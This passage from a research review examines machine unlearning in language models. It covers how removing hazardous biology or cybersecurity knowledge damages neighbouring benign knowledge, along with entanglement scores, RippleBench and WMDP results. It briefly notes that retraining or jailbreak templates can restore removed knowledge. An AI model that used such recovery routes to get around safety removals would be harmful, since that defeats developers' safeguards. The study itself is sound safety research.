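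The retain and adjacent articles served as a control: training treated them alike, so the separation between them should not have changed. It grew, but three to four times less (on a logarithmic scale) than the separation between biology and the retain set. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the adjacent articles contain some biology, which absorption drew toward the reserved weights. The separation between biology and the adjacent subjects grew about two thirds as much as that between biology and the retain set, which is consistent with this explanation.

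Finally, they unlearned biology from every model in three ways: RMU, weighted gradient ascent, and weight divergence regularization. Weighted gradient ascent is a form of gradient difference that concentrates on tokens the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values, so it never uses the biology articles. The table compares the models that used masking for at least 60% of training with the ordinary model, after unlearning had raised each model's biology loss by 0.4.

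| Method | Cost to retained subjects | Cost to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | Lower on average, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The adjacent subjects matter most to someone like the vaccine developer. They are also the hardest to protect, because they are closest to biology and none of the methods trained on them. The fourfold benefit under weighted gradient ascent is therefore encouraging. With RMU, the differences were too small for Wybitul and colleagues to tell whether any model did better than another.

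RMU generally raised retain loss very little, about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularization did, so the choice between these two methods affected retain loss far more than how entangled the model was. But Shilov and colleagues found that a little retraining on biology undid RMU's effect, so the smaller rise doesn't make RMU the better choice if the developer needs the knowledge to be gone.

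The one exception to the pattern was the model with 20% masking under RMU. It did about as well on retained subjects as the more disentangled group, even though it was among the more entangled models on all three measures. Wybitul and colleagues repeated each unlearning run with five random seeds but trained only one model at each level of masking, so chance differences between training runs could explain the exception. Checking this would require training more models.

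### How much the experiment proves

The experiment is the best evidence so far that entanglement in a model is one cause of collateral damage. The texts were identical across models, so differences in memorability or difficulty between forget sets can't explain the result, though they might explain the result of Zhao and colleagues' study. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed other things besides entanglement.

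Masking confines what the model learns from biology articles to a few weights, so the unlearning methods may have done less damage because they could change those weights without changing the others. The experiments on localization make this explanation less likely, particularly the one in which updating random weights worked as well as updating the weights that held the knowledge. However, those experiments used facts about invented authors, and knowledge of a whole field like biology might behave differently.

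Masking also affects how much biology a model learns. In Shilov and colleagues' work, the fully masked model was already much worse at biology than an ordinary one before they deleted anything. Wybitul and colleagues allow for this by measuring each rise in loss from the model's own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may not represent the same amount of forgetting in every model. Weakly learned biology might be easier to remove, which would exaggerate the benefit of disentanglement. However, a model that starts with less biology has less to forget before further rises in loss reflect general damage, which would hide some of the benefit.

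Comparing models with the same initial biology loss would help. For example, researchers could stop training the ordinary model on biology early, while it was as poor at biology as a masked model but still entangled. If it then had a higher retain cost than the masked model, poor knowledge of biology could not fully explain the difference.

Wybitul and colleagues measured entanglement by comparing activations at the last of 16 layers, whereas RMU changed layers 5 to 7. A model could keep biology separate from other subjects at the last layer but still mix them in the middle of the network. Measuring overlap at the layer that RMU targets might explain the exception at 20%, and developers could easily add this check.

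The result may not carry over to hazardous knowledge in a large model. Biology is a broad topic with its own vocabulary, and removing it is different from removing the ability to enhance a virus while keeping the rest of virology. The models are also tiny by current standards. As in the GRAM experiments, loss is only a proxy for ability.

Even if entanglement causes damage, the scores may be of limited use for predicting it. Masking produced unusually large differences between models, whereas Rinberg and colleagues found that damage curves are similar across ordinary models. If their entanglement scores are also similar, the scores will not help a developer choose among them. Comparing subjects within one model is even harder. Wybitul and colleagues warn that the absolute values of their measures are not comparable across pairs of subjects, so a developer can't use them directly to decide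 whether viral enhancement is more entangled with virology than exploit writing is with defensive security.

### Separating representations in a finished model

If overlap causes damage during unlearning, reducing it in a trained model should reduce that damage. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* reduces overlap by adding a term to the unlearning loss. The term pulls the activations for a forget text toward those for a paraphrase of it and pushes them away from those for retained texts. Adding the term to SimNPO lowered the entanglement score from 92.2 to 11.1 on a benchmark of news articles. The term also improved a combined measure of unlearning quality in all 25 pairings of method and benchmark tested.

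That improvement alone does not show that lower overlap was responsible, because changing a model's activations can itself make it forget, as RMU demonstrates. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers first separated the representations without a forgetting objective, then ran an unmodified unlearning method, which worked better than it had without the separation. This result is consistent with that of Wybitul and colleagues, who did something similar during training.

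In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) change the unlearning update rather than the representations. Before computing each update, they remove directions in the activations and gradients that many texts share, so the update mainly affects what is specific to the facts being unlearned. They tested this on WMDP's biology facts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy, measured after an attempt to restore the knowledge, fell 30 times further than with Circuit Breakers, the strongest earlier method, and general performance did not suffer. The result suggests that avoiding shared structure helps with unlearning realistic hazardous facts, but it is only indirect evidence about entanglement because the researchers varied the method rather than the model.

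Tang and Khanna compared two ways of measuring overlap in image classifiers. Some classifiers used ordinary training, and others used sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for regions where the loss is flat. The researchers unlearned images with gradient difference and measured entanglement before and after, using both the variance-based score and a new one based on the Wasserstein distance. Lower values mean less entanglement on both. (Their formula for the variance-based score omits the factor of a half in the denominator, so it gives half the value that Zhao and colleagues' formula would.)

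| Training | Variance score, before | Variance score, after | Wasserstein score, before | Wasserstein score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.7 | 26.1 | 63.0 | 53.5 |
| Sharpness-aware | 49.0 | 26.6 | 59.2 | 52.4 |

Gradient difference roughly halved the variance score but lowered the Wasserstein score by only 11% to 15%. After unlearning, the sharpness-aware classifier was slightly more entangled than the ordinary one by the variance score, but slightly less entangled by the Wasserstein score. Tang and Khanna designed the Wasserstein score to depend less on the clusters' shapes and centres, and they take its results as evidence that sharpness-aware training reduces entanglement. But the differences are small, and flatter models may tolerate unlearning better because of lower curvature rather than lower entanglement.

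The Wasserstein score also does not solve the problem with memorized images. For the classifier with ordinary training, both scores before unlearning were lowest for the most memorized forget set and highest for the moderately memorized one. Yet gradient difference did worst on the most memorized set in both image collections from Tang and Khanna's main experiments. Memorization seems to make unlearning harder in a way that neither score detects, so a developer should measure memorization separately.

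These measures are better suited to estimating damage beforehand than to checking whether unlearning has worked. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 ways of judging whether a model had lost knowledge. One of them, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measured how similarly the unlearned model and a model never trained on the forget set represented the same texts. CKA scored 0.648, where 0.5 is chance, and the best method scored 0.971. Unlearning can rearrange a model's activations without removing knowledge, so a large gap between hazardous and benign activations afterwards is weak evidence that the hazardous knowledge has gone.

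### Scores with similar names

A developer looking for a measure of separability may come across SEPS, short for separability score, which measures something else. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, put a question the model should answer and a question about forgotten material in the same prompt, in either order. They grade both answers by their overlap with the correct text, their similarity in meaning and the verdict of another language model. If $\text{RIS}$ is the average grade on the retain questions and $\text{FIS}$ is the average grade on the forget questions, then

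$$\text{SEPS} = \max(\text{RIS} - \text{FIS},\ 0)$$

A model that averages 0.7 on the retain questions and 0.2 on the forget questions scores 0.5. A model scores zero if it refuses everything or answers everything equally well.

Most unlearned models did badly when a prompt contained more than one question. In a TOFU test where models had to forget 1% of the data, one method scored 0.72 for general usefulness and 0.97 for forgetting on single-question prompts, but its SEPS was only 0.04. When the prompt included a forget question, the model also answered the retain question poorly. Models taught to reply "I don't know" often refused the second of two harmless questions instead. The highest SEPS among the ten existing methods was 0.28.

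These failures reveal little about how the model stores the two kinds of knowledge. The model could often answer the retain question when it was asked alone, so the knowledge was still there and the forget question had interfered with its use. When Jeung and colleagues included mixed prompts in unlearning, the models became much better at handling them. SEPS is therefore useful for testing how an unlearned model will respond to a user who asks about vaccines and viral enhancement in one message, but a developer can't use it to predict how much useful knowledge a model will lose in unlearning.

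The "entanglement score" in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* measures how strongly a fact is connected to other facts in the forget set. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The score helps explain which forgotten facts a model may still reveal, but it does not estimate collateral damage because it leaves out the retain set.

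## Predicting collateral damage from the texts alone

A developer can compare the embeddings of a forget set and benign texts without running the model to be unlearned, and computing each embedding takes a fraction of a second. If unlearning mostly damages whatever resembles the forget set, the distance between embeddings may be enough to identify the subjects at risk. Two projects have measured damage at many distances from the target, and their results can be used to check this.

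### Damage at increasing distance

Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench from WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. They had a language model name the main topic of each question, which gave 584 distinct topics. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 Wikipedia articles with the most similar embeddings. The language model then listed facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them. This produced 352,961 different questions, ordered by distance from a hazardous topic. For influenza B virus, the ten nearest articles include influenza A virus and the H3N2 strain. Rhinovirus comes between 50th and 100th, and herd immunity between 250th and 500th. Articles beyond that are unrelated, such as one about a cyberattack on the British Library.

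A ripple curve shows how much accuracy the model loses at each distance. If $A_{\text{before}}(c)$ and $A_{\text{after}}(c)$ are its accuracy on topic $c$ before and after unlearning, and $d(c)$ is the distance of $c$ from the target, the curve is

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[A_{\text{before}}(c) - A_{\text{after}}(c) \mid d(c) = x\right]$$

Suppose a model scores 70% at every distance before unlearning. Afterwards it scores 45% on the nearest articles, 60% around the 100th nearest and 68% around the 500th. The loss therefore shrinks with distance, from 25 points to 10 and then to 2. A vaccine developer would want the loss to be close to zero on the topics that vaccine research depends on.

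Rinberg and colleagues drew these curves for eight unlearning methods applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All eight reduced accuracy most near the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. The recovery was smooth for ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. Gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to resist later retraining, reduced accuracy a good deal at every distance. Earlier tests of the same models on MMLU had found little loss of general ability. The methods that reduced accuracy most near the target also tended to do the most damage further away, so the curves partly reflect the strength of the unlearning.

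The far end of the curve is also hard to interpret. The models had unlearned WMDP's biology as a whole, but RippleBench measures distance from one topic at a time. An article can be 400th in the list for one hazardous topic and second for another, and Rinberg and colleagues count it at both distances. Each question appears about eight times on average. Counting articles at several distances probably makes damage seem to spread further than it does, because some of the "distant" articles are close to another part of the forget set. Rinberg and colleagues mention the option of using only each article's smallest distance, which would remove the problem.

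### The gap beside the target

Unlearned models do much worse on WMDP's own questions than on the nearest RippleBench questions. Rinberg and colleagues suggest this is because current methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. If so, an attacker could recover some of the knowledge by asking about a neighbouring topic. The gap is smaller when they plot accuracy against cosine similarity instead of rank, since articles several places apart in the ranking can be almost equally similar to the target.

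Some of the gap may come from differences between the tests. WMDP's biology questions and forget texts come from research papers, while RippleBench tests encyclopedia facts. A model could lose specialist findings about a virus but keep the basic facts, which is the result a vaccine developer would want.

The answer keys differ too. In RippleBench the correct answer is B or C about 82% of the time, so a model that always chose C would score 44%, and one that always chose D would score 8%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons before and after unlearning, because both models answer the same questions. But it would if unlearning made a model favour one letter. Shuffling the answer options would remove the imbalance.

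### Predicting the damage before unlearning

Su and colleagues tried to predict collateral damage from the texts alone. They made 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, with ten sets from each of ten subject clusters. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to unlearn each set separately, using three methods: gradient ascent, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words to be forgotten.

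In all six combinations of model and method, average damage fell with distance but did not disappear, as in the earlier figures for Llama under gradient ascent, where perplexity rose 5.2-fold, 3.8-fold and 2.4-fold. NPO and UNDIAL had much smaller effects, raising perplexity on the forget texts by only 5% to 65%.

Even the gradient-ascent runs left most of the knowledge in place. On multiple-choice questions about the passages, Llama's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.1% for the forget texts, by 3.6 points for passages on the same subject, and by 2.9 points for those on other subjects. A developer removing hazardous knowledge would want to remove much more of it, and the pattern of damage might then change.

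Su and colleagues try to predict their collateral damage ratio, $\rho$, which is the rise in log perplexity on the evaluation texts divided by the rise on the forget texts. With Llama's average figures, $\rho$ is $\log 3.8 / \log 5.2 \approx 0.81$ for evaluation texts on the same subject and $\log 2.4 / \log 5.2 \approx 0.53$ for those on other subjects. The ratio is unreliable when a model has forgotten very little. If perplexity rises by 5% on the forget texts, for example, $\rho$ is 0.61 when perplexity rises by 3% on the evaluation texts and 0.80 when it rises by 4%.

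The predictor takes 80 features of the two sets of texts and no gradients. The features include passage length, variety of vocabulary, how similar the passages in a set are to one another, and the distance between the sets' average embeddings. Su and colleagues fitted three kinds of regression, then tested them by leaving out each of nine subjects in turn and predicting the damage from forgetting it. They also tested them on a tenth subject that they had kept aside throughout.

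The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in $\rho$ that the predictions explain. A developer would have to choose a regression before seeing results for a new subject, so the middle column uses the one that did best in the first test.

| Model and method | Nine subjects, each left out in turn | Tenth subject, same regression | Tenth subject, best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
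| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The predictions remained largely accurate for UNDIAL but lost much of their accuracy for gradient ascent. For Qwen under gradient ascent, the $R^2$ of a second regression that had practically tied for best in the first test fell to 0.26 on the tenth subject. One new subject is too few to estimate the typical drop.

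Su and colleagues recommend using the predictor to rank forget sets by risk, so rank correlation matters more than $R^2$. The paper's figures for it conflict. For UNDIAL, the paper reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 across both models in one place and 0.59 for Llama in another, apparently for the same test. The predictor would be a good screening tool if the higher figures are right, but a correlation of 0.59 would mean that it puts many pairs of forget sets in the wrong order.

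The most important feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets, with less damage when they were further apart. Damage was greater when the forget passages were longer or closely resembled one another. Features of the evaluation texts alone mattered less. For Llama under gradient ascent, a predictor that used only the average embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for one that used all 80 features. Under NPO the figures were 0.35 and 0.56, and under UNDIAL the two predictors were about equal.

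The ratio of passage lengths was also among the stronger features. If a developer compares long papers on viral enhancement with short texts on vaccines, the prediction might partly reflect that difference in length.

The predictor takes only texts as input, but it has to be fitted to damage measured in actual unlearning runs. Su and colleagues fitted it separately for each model and method, using 90 runs each time. A developer with a new model would have to repeat those runs or hope that a predictor fitted to another model still works. Once the developer has a predictor, checking each new forget set takes almost no compute.

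### Distance in a knowledge graph

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* uses a graph of people, places and things, with a link between any two that appear together in the source texts. Its main entanglement score for a question adds up the names the question mentions, giving less weight to those further from a few central names:

$$E = \sum_{n} f(n) \times 0.85^{\,h(n)}$$

Here $f(n)$ is the number of times the question mentions name $n$, and $h(n)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest central name. A question that mentions Harry Potter, who is a central name, and a minor character two links away, once each, scores $1 + 0.85^2 \approx 1.72$.

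The researchers used this score, other graph measures, the unlearning method, the size of the model, and the subject and the style of the question to predict whether a model would state the correct fact. On new questions, the best accuracy was 78% and the best AUC was 0.83. (AUC is the chance that the predictor scores a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is guessing.) When they fitted the predictor to questions about Harry Potter and tested it on US senators, or the reverse, the AUC was only 0.65 to 0.69. A third of the cases came from models before unlearning, so some of the accuracy comes from knowing whether a model had undergone unlearning.

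To estimate damage to useful knowledge, a vaccine developer would need a different graph, perhaps one linking viruses, genes and laboratory techniques. But facts that are far apart in a graph can still be close together in a model's representations. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) point this out in *GONE* about their benchmark, which draws facts from the public database Wikidata and keeps the objects of retained and forgotten facts more than three links apart.

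### What looking inside the model could add

Given these results, a developer might reasonably question whether gradient diagnostics are worth computing. Text embeddings computed without any information about the model being unlearned can explain at least half of the variation in damage in nearly every setting that Su and colleagues tested. No gradient score has a comparable record with language models, and gradient cosines also suffer from batch noise and curvature.

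The predictions may succeed partly because the comparisons are easy. About a tenth of the pairs that Su and colleagues could form have both sets from the same subject. Suppose the damage ratio varies evenly between 0.75 and 0.85 for those pairs and between 0.45 and 0.55 for the rest. A predictor that used only whether the subjects matched would have an $R^2$ of about 0.91, yet it couldn't predict which of two sets on the same subject would be damaged more. A vaccine developer already expects more damage to virology than to medieval history. It would be more useful to predict which parts of virology are most at risk, and the $R^2$ within each subject would better measure how well a predictor does that.

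Text similarity did not predict damage in the fine-tuning experiments by Jin and Ren, where gradients also predicted it poorly. Its correlation with the rise in loss was −0.05 when they compared words and 0.02 when they compared embeddings. Jin and Ren studied ordinary training and predicted damage to single documents, whereas Su and colleagues studied unlearning and averaged over sets of passages. Either difference could explain why their results differ.

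Other evidence suggests that damage depends on what a model has learned, which can't be determined from the texts alone. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) reports that unlearning some training examples also reduced memorization of similar training examples, but had no significant effect on similar examples that the model had never trained on. A predictor based on similarity would predict the same damage to both groups. The difference is partly because the model had no memorization of the unseen examples to lose.

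Liang and Li found something comparable in a language model trained on TOFU's invented authors. With several unlearning methods, examples that the model had learned in a more general way were easier to unlearn selectively than examples it had learned poorly. The biographies all follow one template, so similarity of wording is unlikely to explain much of the difference. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) uses the model's circuits, the internal parts that work together to produce an answer, to score how hard an example will be to forget. Forget sets scored as easy and forget sets scored as hard had different results under the same unlearning algorithm. A developer needs to know how hard an example is to forget as well as how much collateral damage forgetting it would cause.

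Similarity in sentence structure matters as well as similarity in subject. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes evidence that a retain set protects a model better when its sentences are structured like those in the forget set. Embeddings designed to capture meaning could miss this similarity.

The closest tests of internal measures come from knowledge editing, in which researchers change a single fact in a trained model. If they change an actor's nationality, the model's answer about the actor's language should also change, but unrelated facts should not. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) computed the cosine between the gradient for the edited fact and the gradients for other facts. This cosine had a correlation of up to 0.85 with how well the edit carried over to facts that should change. They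 found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same. This is discouraging for unlearning, because collateral damage is a change in facts that should stay the same.

Representations may predict collateral damage better than gradients do. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, compared edits using three internal measures. Models lost more of the facts they were supposed to keep when those facts were densely packed together, and when their activations at the edited layer were close to those of the edited fact. A measure of how facts move together when the weights change predicted these losses less well. In unlearning, *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) similarly reports that retained examples closer to the forget set in representation space lost more accuracy.

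However, facts that are close in a model's representations usually have similar texts too, so these results don't show that the internal measure adds information beyond the texts. The direct test would be to add activation distances and gradient dot products to Su and colleagues' 80 features and see whether predictions for unseen subjects improve. An improvement only for pairs within one subject would still be valuable, since a vaccine developer finds those pairs hardest to judge.

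In principle, internal measures have one clear advantage over scores based only on texts. A text-only score is the same for every model, so it can't be used to predict whether unlearning will damage one model less than another. How much this matters depends on how much models differ.

### Whether damage belongs to the method or the model

Rinberg and colleagues concluded that ripple curves are a property of the unlearning method, because different models produced nearly identical curves. However, they ran ELM on only four models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B) and RMU on only two of those, Llama and Zephyr. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral, so the four models come from only three original training runs.

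Other researchers have found large differences between models. With the same settings, gradient ascent raised perplexity on Su and colleagues' forget texts 12.9-fold in Qwen and 5.2-fold in Llama. Dahal and colleagues scored forgetting from 0 to 1 by how little of the correct answer a model still gave. Gradient ascent raised the score from 0.07 to 0.24 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.25 to 0.99 in Mistral-7B.

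But these figures measure how much each model forgot, which a developer can change by adjusting the learning rate or the number of steps. They don't show whether one model would lose more useful knowledge than another at the same level of forgetting. Wybitul and colleagues tested this by varying only the model, and found that the loss of useful knowledge differed about fourfold between models under two of three methods.

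Both findings can hold if ordinarily trained models are about equally entangled. Suppose the loss of accuracy at distance $x$ is $m(x) \times e$, where $m(x)$ depends on the method and $e$ on how entangled the model is. If $e$ lies between 0.95 and 1.05 for ordinary models, a typical loss of 20 points will vary only from 19 to 21, and their curves will look the same. A model trained to keep the subjects apart might have an $e$ of 0.25 and lose 5 points. If entanglement varies this little among ordinary models, comparing them can't reveal its effect. In that case, comparing models' internal scores would help a developer only if one of the models had unusual training, such as gradient routing.

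Ordinary models may not be so alike. Jin and Ren described fine-tuning damage with three numbers for each task and three for each document. This explained over 88% of the variation in two older model families, Pythia and MPT, but only about 65% in the newer OLMo2. The pattern of damage may therefore be more complicated in more capable models.

The two studies also used different measures: Wybitul and colleagues measured loss, whereas RippleBench uses multiple-choice questions. Under RMU, retain loss rose very little in every model, so a fourfold difference in that rise might not change any multiple-choice answers. RippleBench could therefore show identical curves for models that differ in entanglement.

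Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring the overlap between hazardous and benign texts in Llama, Mistral and Yi and drawing ripple curves for all three at the same level of forgetting, using loss as well as accuracy. If the overlap differed widely between the models but their loss curves were the same, entanglement would matter less in ordinary models than Wybitul and colleagues' results suggest.

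## Pathogen knowledge and offensive cyber skill compared

Most of the experiments described so far removed knowledge of biology or of made-up facts, so their results may not carry over to hacking. Much dangerous knowledge of pathogens consists of specific findings and laboratory protocols, some of which appear in only a few papers. Attacking software depends more on reading code, working out how it could fail and trying things until one works. A model can learn most of this from ordinary programming.

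### Facts and skills

If a model knows a fact only because it read one of a dozen papers, the developer can leave those papers out of the training data or try to make the model unlearn them. If the fact is the result of a laboratory experiment, the model is unlikely to work it out by reasoning alone. Developers can't target a skill this way because it doesn't come from a short list of sources.

Suppose an attack on a program takes five steps, and a model has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step half the time, independently of the others, the attack works about 3% of the time. If general improvements raise the success rate at each step to 90%, the attack works 59% of the time, even though nobody trained the model to attack anything. Getting back to 3% by making the model worse at every step would undo those improvements. But if one step is useful only to attackers, the developer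 could get the same result by cutting the success rate at that step to 5% and leaving the other four alone. How separable hacking is from general skill therefore depends on whether such a step exists and whether the developer can find it.

Both fields combine facts with practical know-how. Li and colleagues note that WMDP's biology questions cover some practical know-how, such as troubleshooting experiments, and cyber attackers rely on many facts, such as the details of published vulnerabilities. An attacker can also supply facts a model lacks in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lacked specific biology findings but answered well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract.

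### Damage to the closest benign subjects

The 2024 WMDP paper reported the first results for both fields. Li and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, using an early form of RMU called CUT. CUT replaces RMU's random direction with the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one calling it a novice in a hazardous topic and the other calling it an expert.

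The damage followed the same pattern in both fields. The model stayed about as accurate on MMLU's college biology and college computer science questions but became much less accurate on virology and computer security, including introductory material. The overall MMLU score barely reflected these losses, falling only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

The choice of retain set probably contributed. Li and colleagues had collected benign biology and computing texts to protect these neighbouring subjects, but they found that CUT worked better with Wikitext. Training on closely related texts risked teaching the model what it was supposed to forget. This suggests entanglement, but it doesn't show whether biology or computing is worse affected.

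They also tested three older unlearning methods on the same model. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing scores 25.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 |

SCRUB removed half of the model's margin above chance in biology and a quarter of it in cybersecurity. SSD removed a larger share in cybersecurity than in biology, so which field looks easier to remove depends on the method. The MMLU scores don't resolve this, because each method was applied to both subjects at once and the drop in MMLU can't be attributed to either one.

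Xiao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in their WMDP experiments by unlearning the two subjects separately. Removing biology lowered MMLU scores more than removing cybersecurity did in all nine combinations of forget loss and gradient treatment. With SimNPO, for example, the gap between the two MMLU scores was about 25 points without gradient treatment and about one point with SAGO.

This result has two possible explanations besides hacking being easier to separate. First, the original model scored 39 points above chance on the biology questions and only 19 above on cybersecurity, so there was about twice as much knowledge to remove in biology. Second, of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, about 2,200 cover biology and medicine and only about 400 cover computing. Damage to related knowledge in biology and medicine therefore lowers the overall score more than equally severe damage in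 computing.

In biology, later work suggests that the loss of virology knowledge in 2024 was due in good part to the method. O'Brien and colleagues used filtering to keep out much of the same hazardous knowledge, and they describe the effect on general tests that included virology as minor.

### Whether coding survives

Two recent papers report removing cybersecurity knowledge with almost no loss of general knowledge. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. They report slightly worse results for RMU, with 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions and 57.5% on MMLU.

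A fall of less than one point on MMLU, or about 120 questions, could hide a large loss of computing knowledge. Four of MMLU's 57 subjects are on computing (computer security, machine learning, and computer science at two levels), with 412 questions in total. If all the lost answers were in those four subjects, accuracy on them would have dropped by 29 points. The overall score would be the same if the losses were spread across every subject.

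Concentrated losses are quite plausible with this method. It leaves the weights unchanged and uses a small separate model to compare each question with clusters of forget texts. If the question is close enough to a cluster, the method rotates the model's activations away from those typical of that cluster. Other questions go through the unmodified model, so the method was unlikely to lower scores on MMLU's history questions. But a question about finding a flaw to patch it resembles one about finding a flaw to exploit it, and a filter that works by topic might well treat them alike.

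MMLU also doesn't test whether a model can write a program. After unlearning, a model could become much worse at debugging without losing points on the computing questions, or it could lose points and still code well. To measure the effect on coding, researchers would have to give the model programming tasks before and after unlearning and run the code it wrote.

The result is weak evidence about entanglement because the knowledge stays in the weights. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to the weights can recover the original model. In a test on TOFU, their filter caught only 86% of the questions about forgotten authors, and 74% when the researchers wrapped the questions in common jailbreak templates.

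In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) come closer to testing coding knowledge. They train a classifier on a model's internal activations to recognize instructions that call for the unwanted knowledge. They then train the model until the classifier can no longer recognize those instructions, retrain the classifier, and repeat. Another loss term keeps the model's responses to benign instructions close to the original ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the method sharply reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and raised the loss on written answers. It did negligible damage on a set of general computing questions.

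This is better evidence than an overall MMLU score because the test covers the relevant field. But knowing about computing is different from being able to program, and general computing is less closely related to hacking than defensive security is. A company that wants a model to review its code for vulnerabilities would need to test that skill directly.

### What the WMDP questions measure

The cybersecurity questions in WMDP partly test ordinary skills. In an early version of the benchmark, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions involved reviewing assembly code, reviewing functions or dissecting network packets, which programmers and defenders need to do as much as attackers do.

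This makes a low score after unlearning hard to interpret. If the model can no longer tell what a piece of assembly code does, it has lost a useful ability. If it can still tell but fails on questions that look like WMDP's, the unlearning has only disrupted its answers to that kind of question. The developer wanted neither outcome. Asking the model to explain similar code in an everyday programming task would help show which one occurred.

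The biology questions are better supported than the cybersecurity questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release. Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B were about as accurate on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning with CUT. Unlearning the public material therefore also lowered accuracy on the more hazardous private questions. The researchers report no such check for cybersecurity.

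Even so, some of the biology questions cover material of doubtful value to an attacker. Li and colleagues write that the categories on reverse genetics and wider access to pathogens consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person could easily find online. The questions on historical bioweapons also draw on public information. Removing all this knowledge from a model will lower its WMDP score but will barely hinder an attacker who can use a search engine.

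In other cases, the knowledge is useful but people disagree about who needs it. Li and colleagues accept that research on viral vectors greatly benefits gene therapy, but they doubt that the general public gains much from easy access to it. A developer whose customers include gene-therapy companies might disagree. Reporting accuracy separately for each category would show whether unlearning had removed knowledge of pathogen enhancement or mostly knowledge of vectors and history.

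Knowing about hacking is also different from being able to do it. A real attack requires many decisions without the listed options of a multiple-choice test, and the attacker has to notice when something has failed and try another way. A model might therefore score 25% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and still be able to break into a computer.

### Four subjects in one model

GRAM allows a more even comparison because Roland and colleagues built all four removable subjects into the same model, with about the same amount of text for each.

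| Subject | Texts used | Related texts in the general data |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | Papers from Europe PMC, an archive of life-science research | Educational web pages |
| Cybersecurity | Research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems | General research papers and program code |
| Nuclear physics | Papers from the US Department of Energy and a preprint archive | General research papers |
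| Lisp | Program code | Code in other languages |

Roland and colleagues gradually turned each module from fully off to fully on. In all four cases, the compute ratio on the module's own subject rose steadily to about 1, the level of an ordinary model (about 0.98 for virology), while the ratio on general text stayed flat. In this experiment, cybersecurity and Lisp were therefore no harder than virology to switch on and off without disturbing general text.

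The comparison is not perfectly even, because the model was trained on Lisp more often than on the other subjects. More importantly, the cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, which differ greatly from hacking practice. One of the sentences used to illustrate its effect defines the success rate of an attack that makes a "victim model" misclassify examples. "Victim model" is a term from research on fooling machine-learning systems. With the module off, the loss rose on words such as "attack" and "misclassify". A model that predicts those words badly has lost some of a research field's vocabulary, but it may be as good as before at finding a flaw in a program.

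Lisp is closer to a skill because the texts are working code. But the general data contained 2.4 billion tokens of code in other languages, 60 times the amount of Lisp. A model could learn how loops, functions and data structures work from that code. Switching off the Lisp module might then make the model get Lisp's syntax and function names wrong without affecting its ability to plan a program. As Anthropic points out, the experiments didn't include real tasks, so they can't show whether this happened.

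Scale could also affect skills more than facts. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. This might mean little more than better guessing when a fact appears only in the removed papers, but for programming it could mean that the general part of the model is becoming able to do the dangerous task by itself.

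### Exploit skill in Mythos Preview

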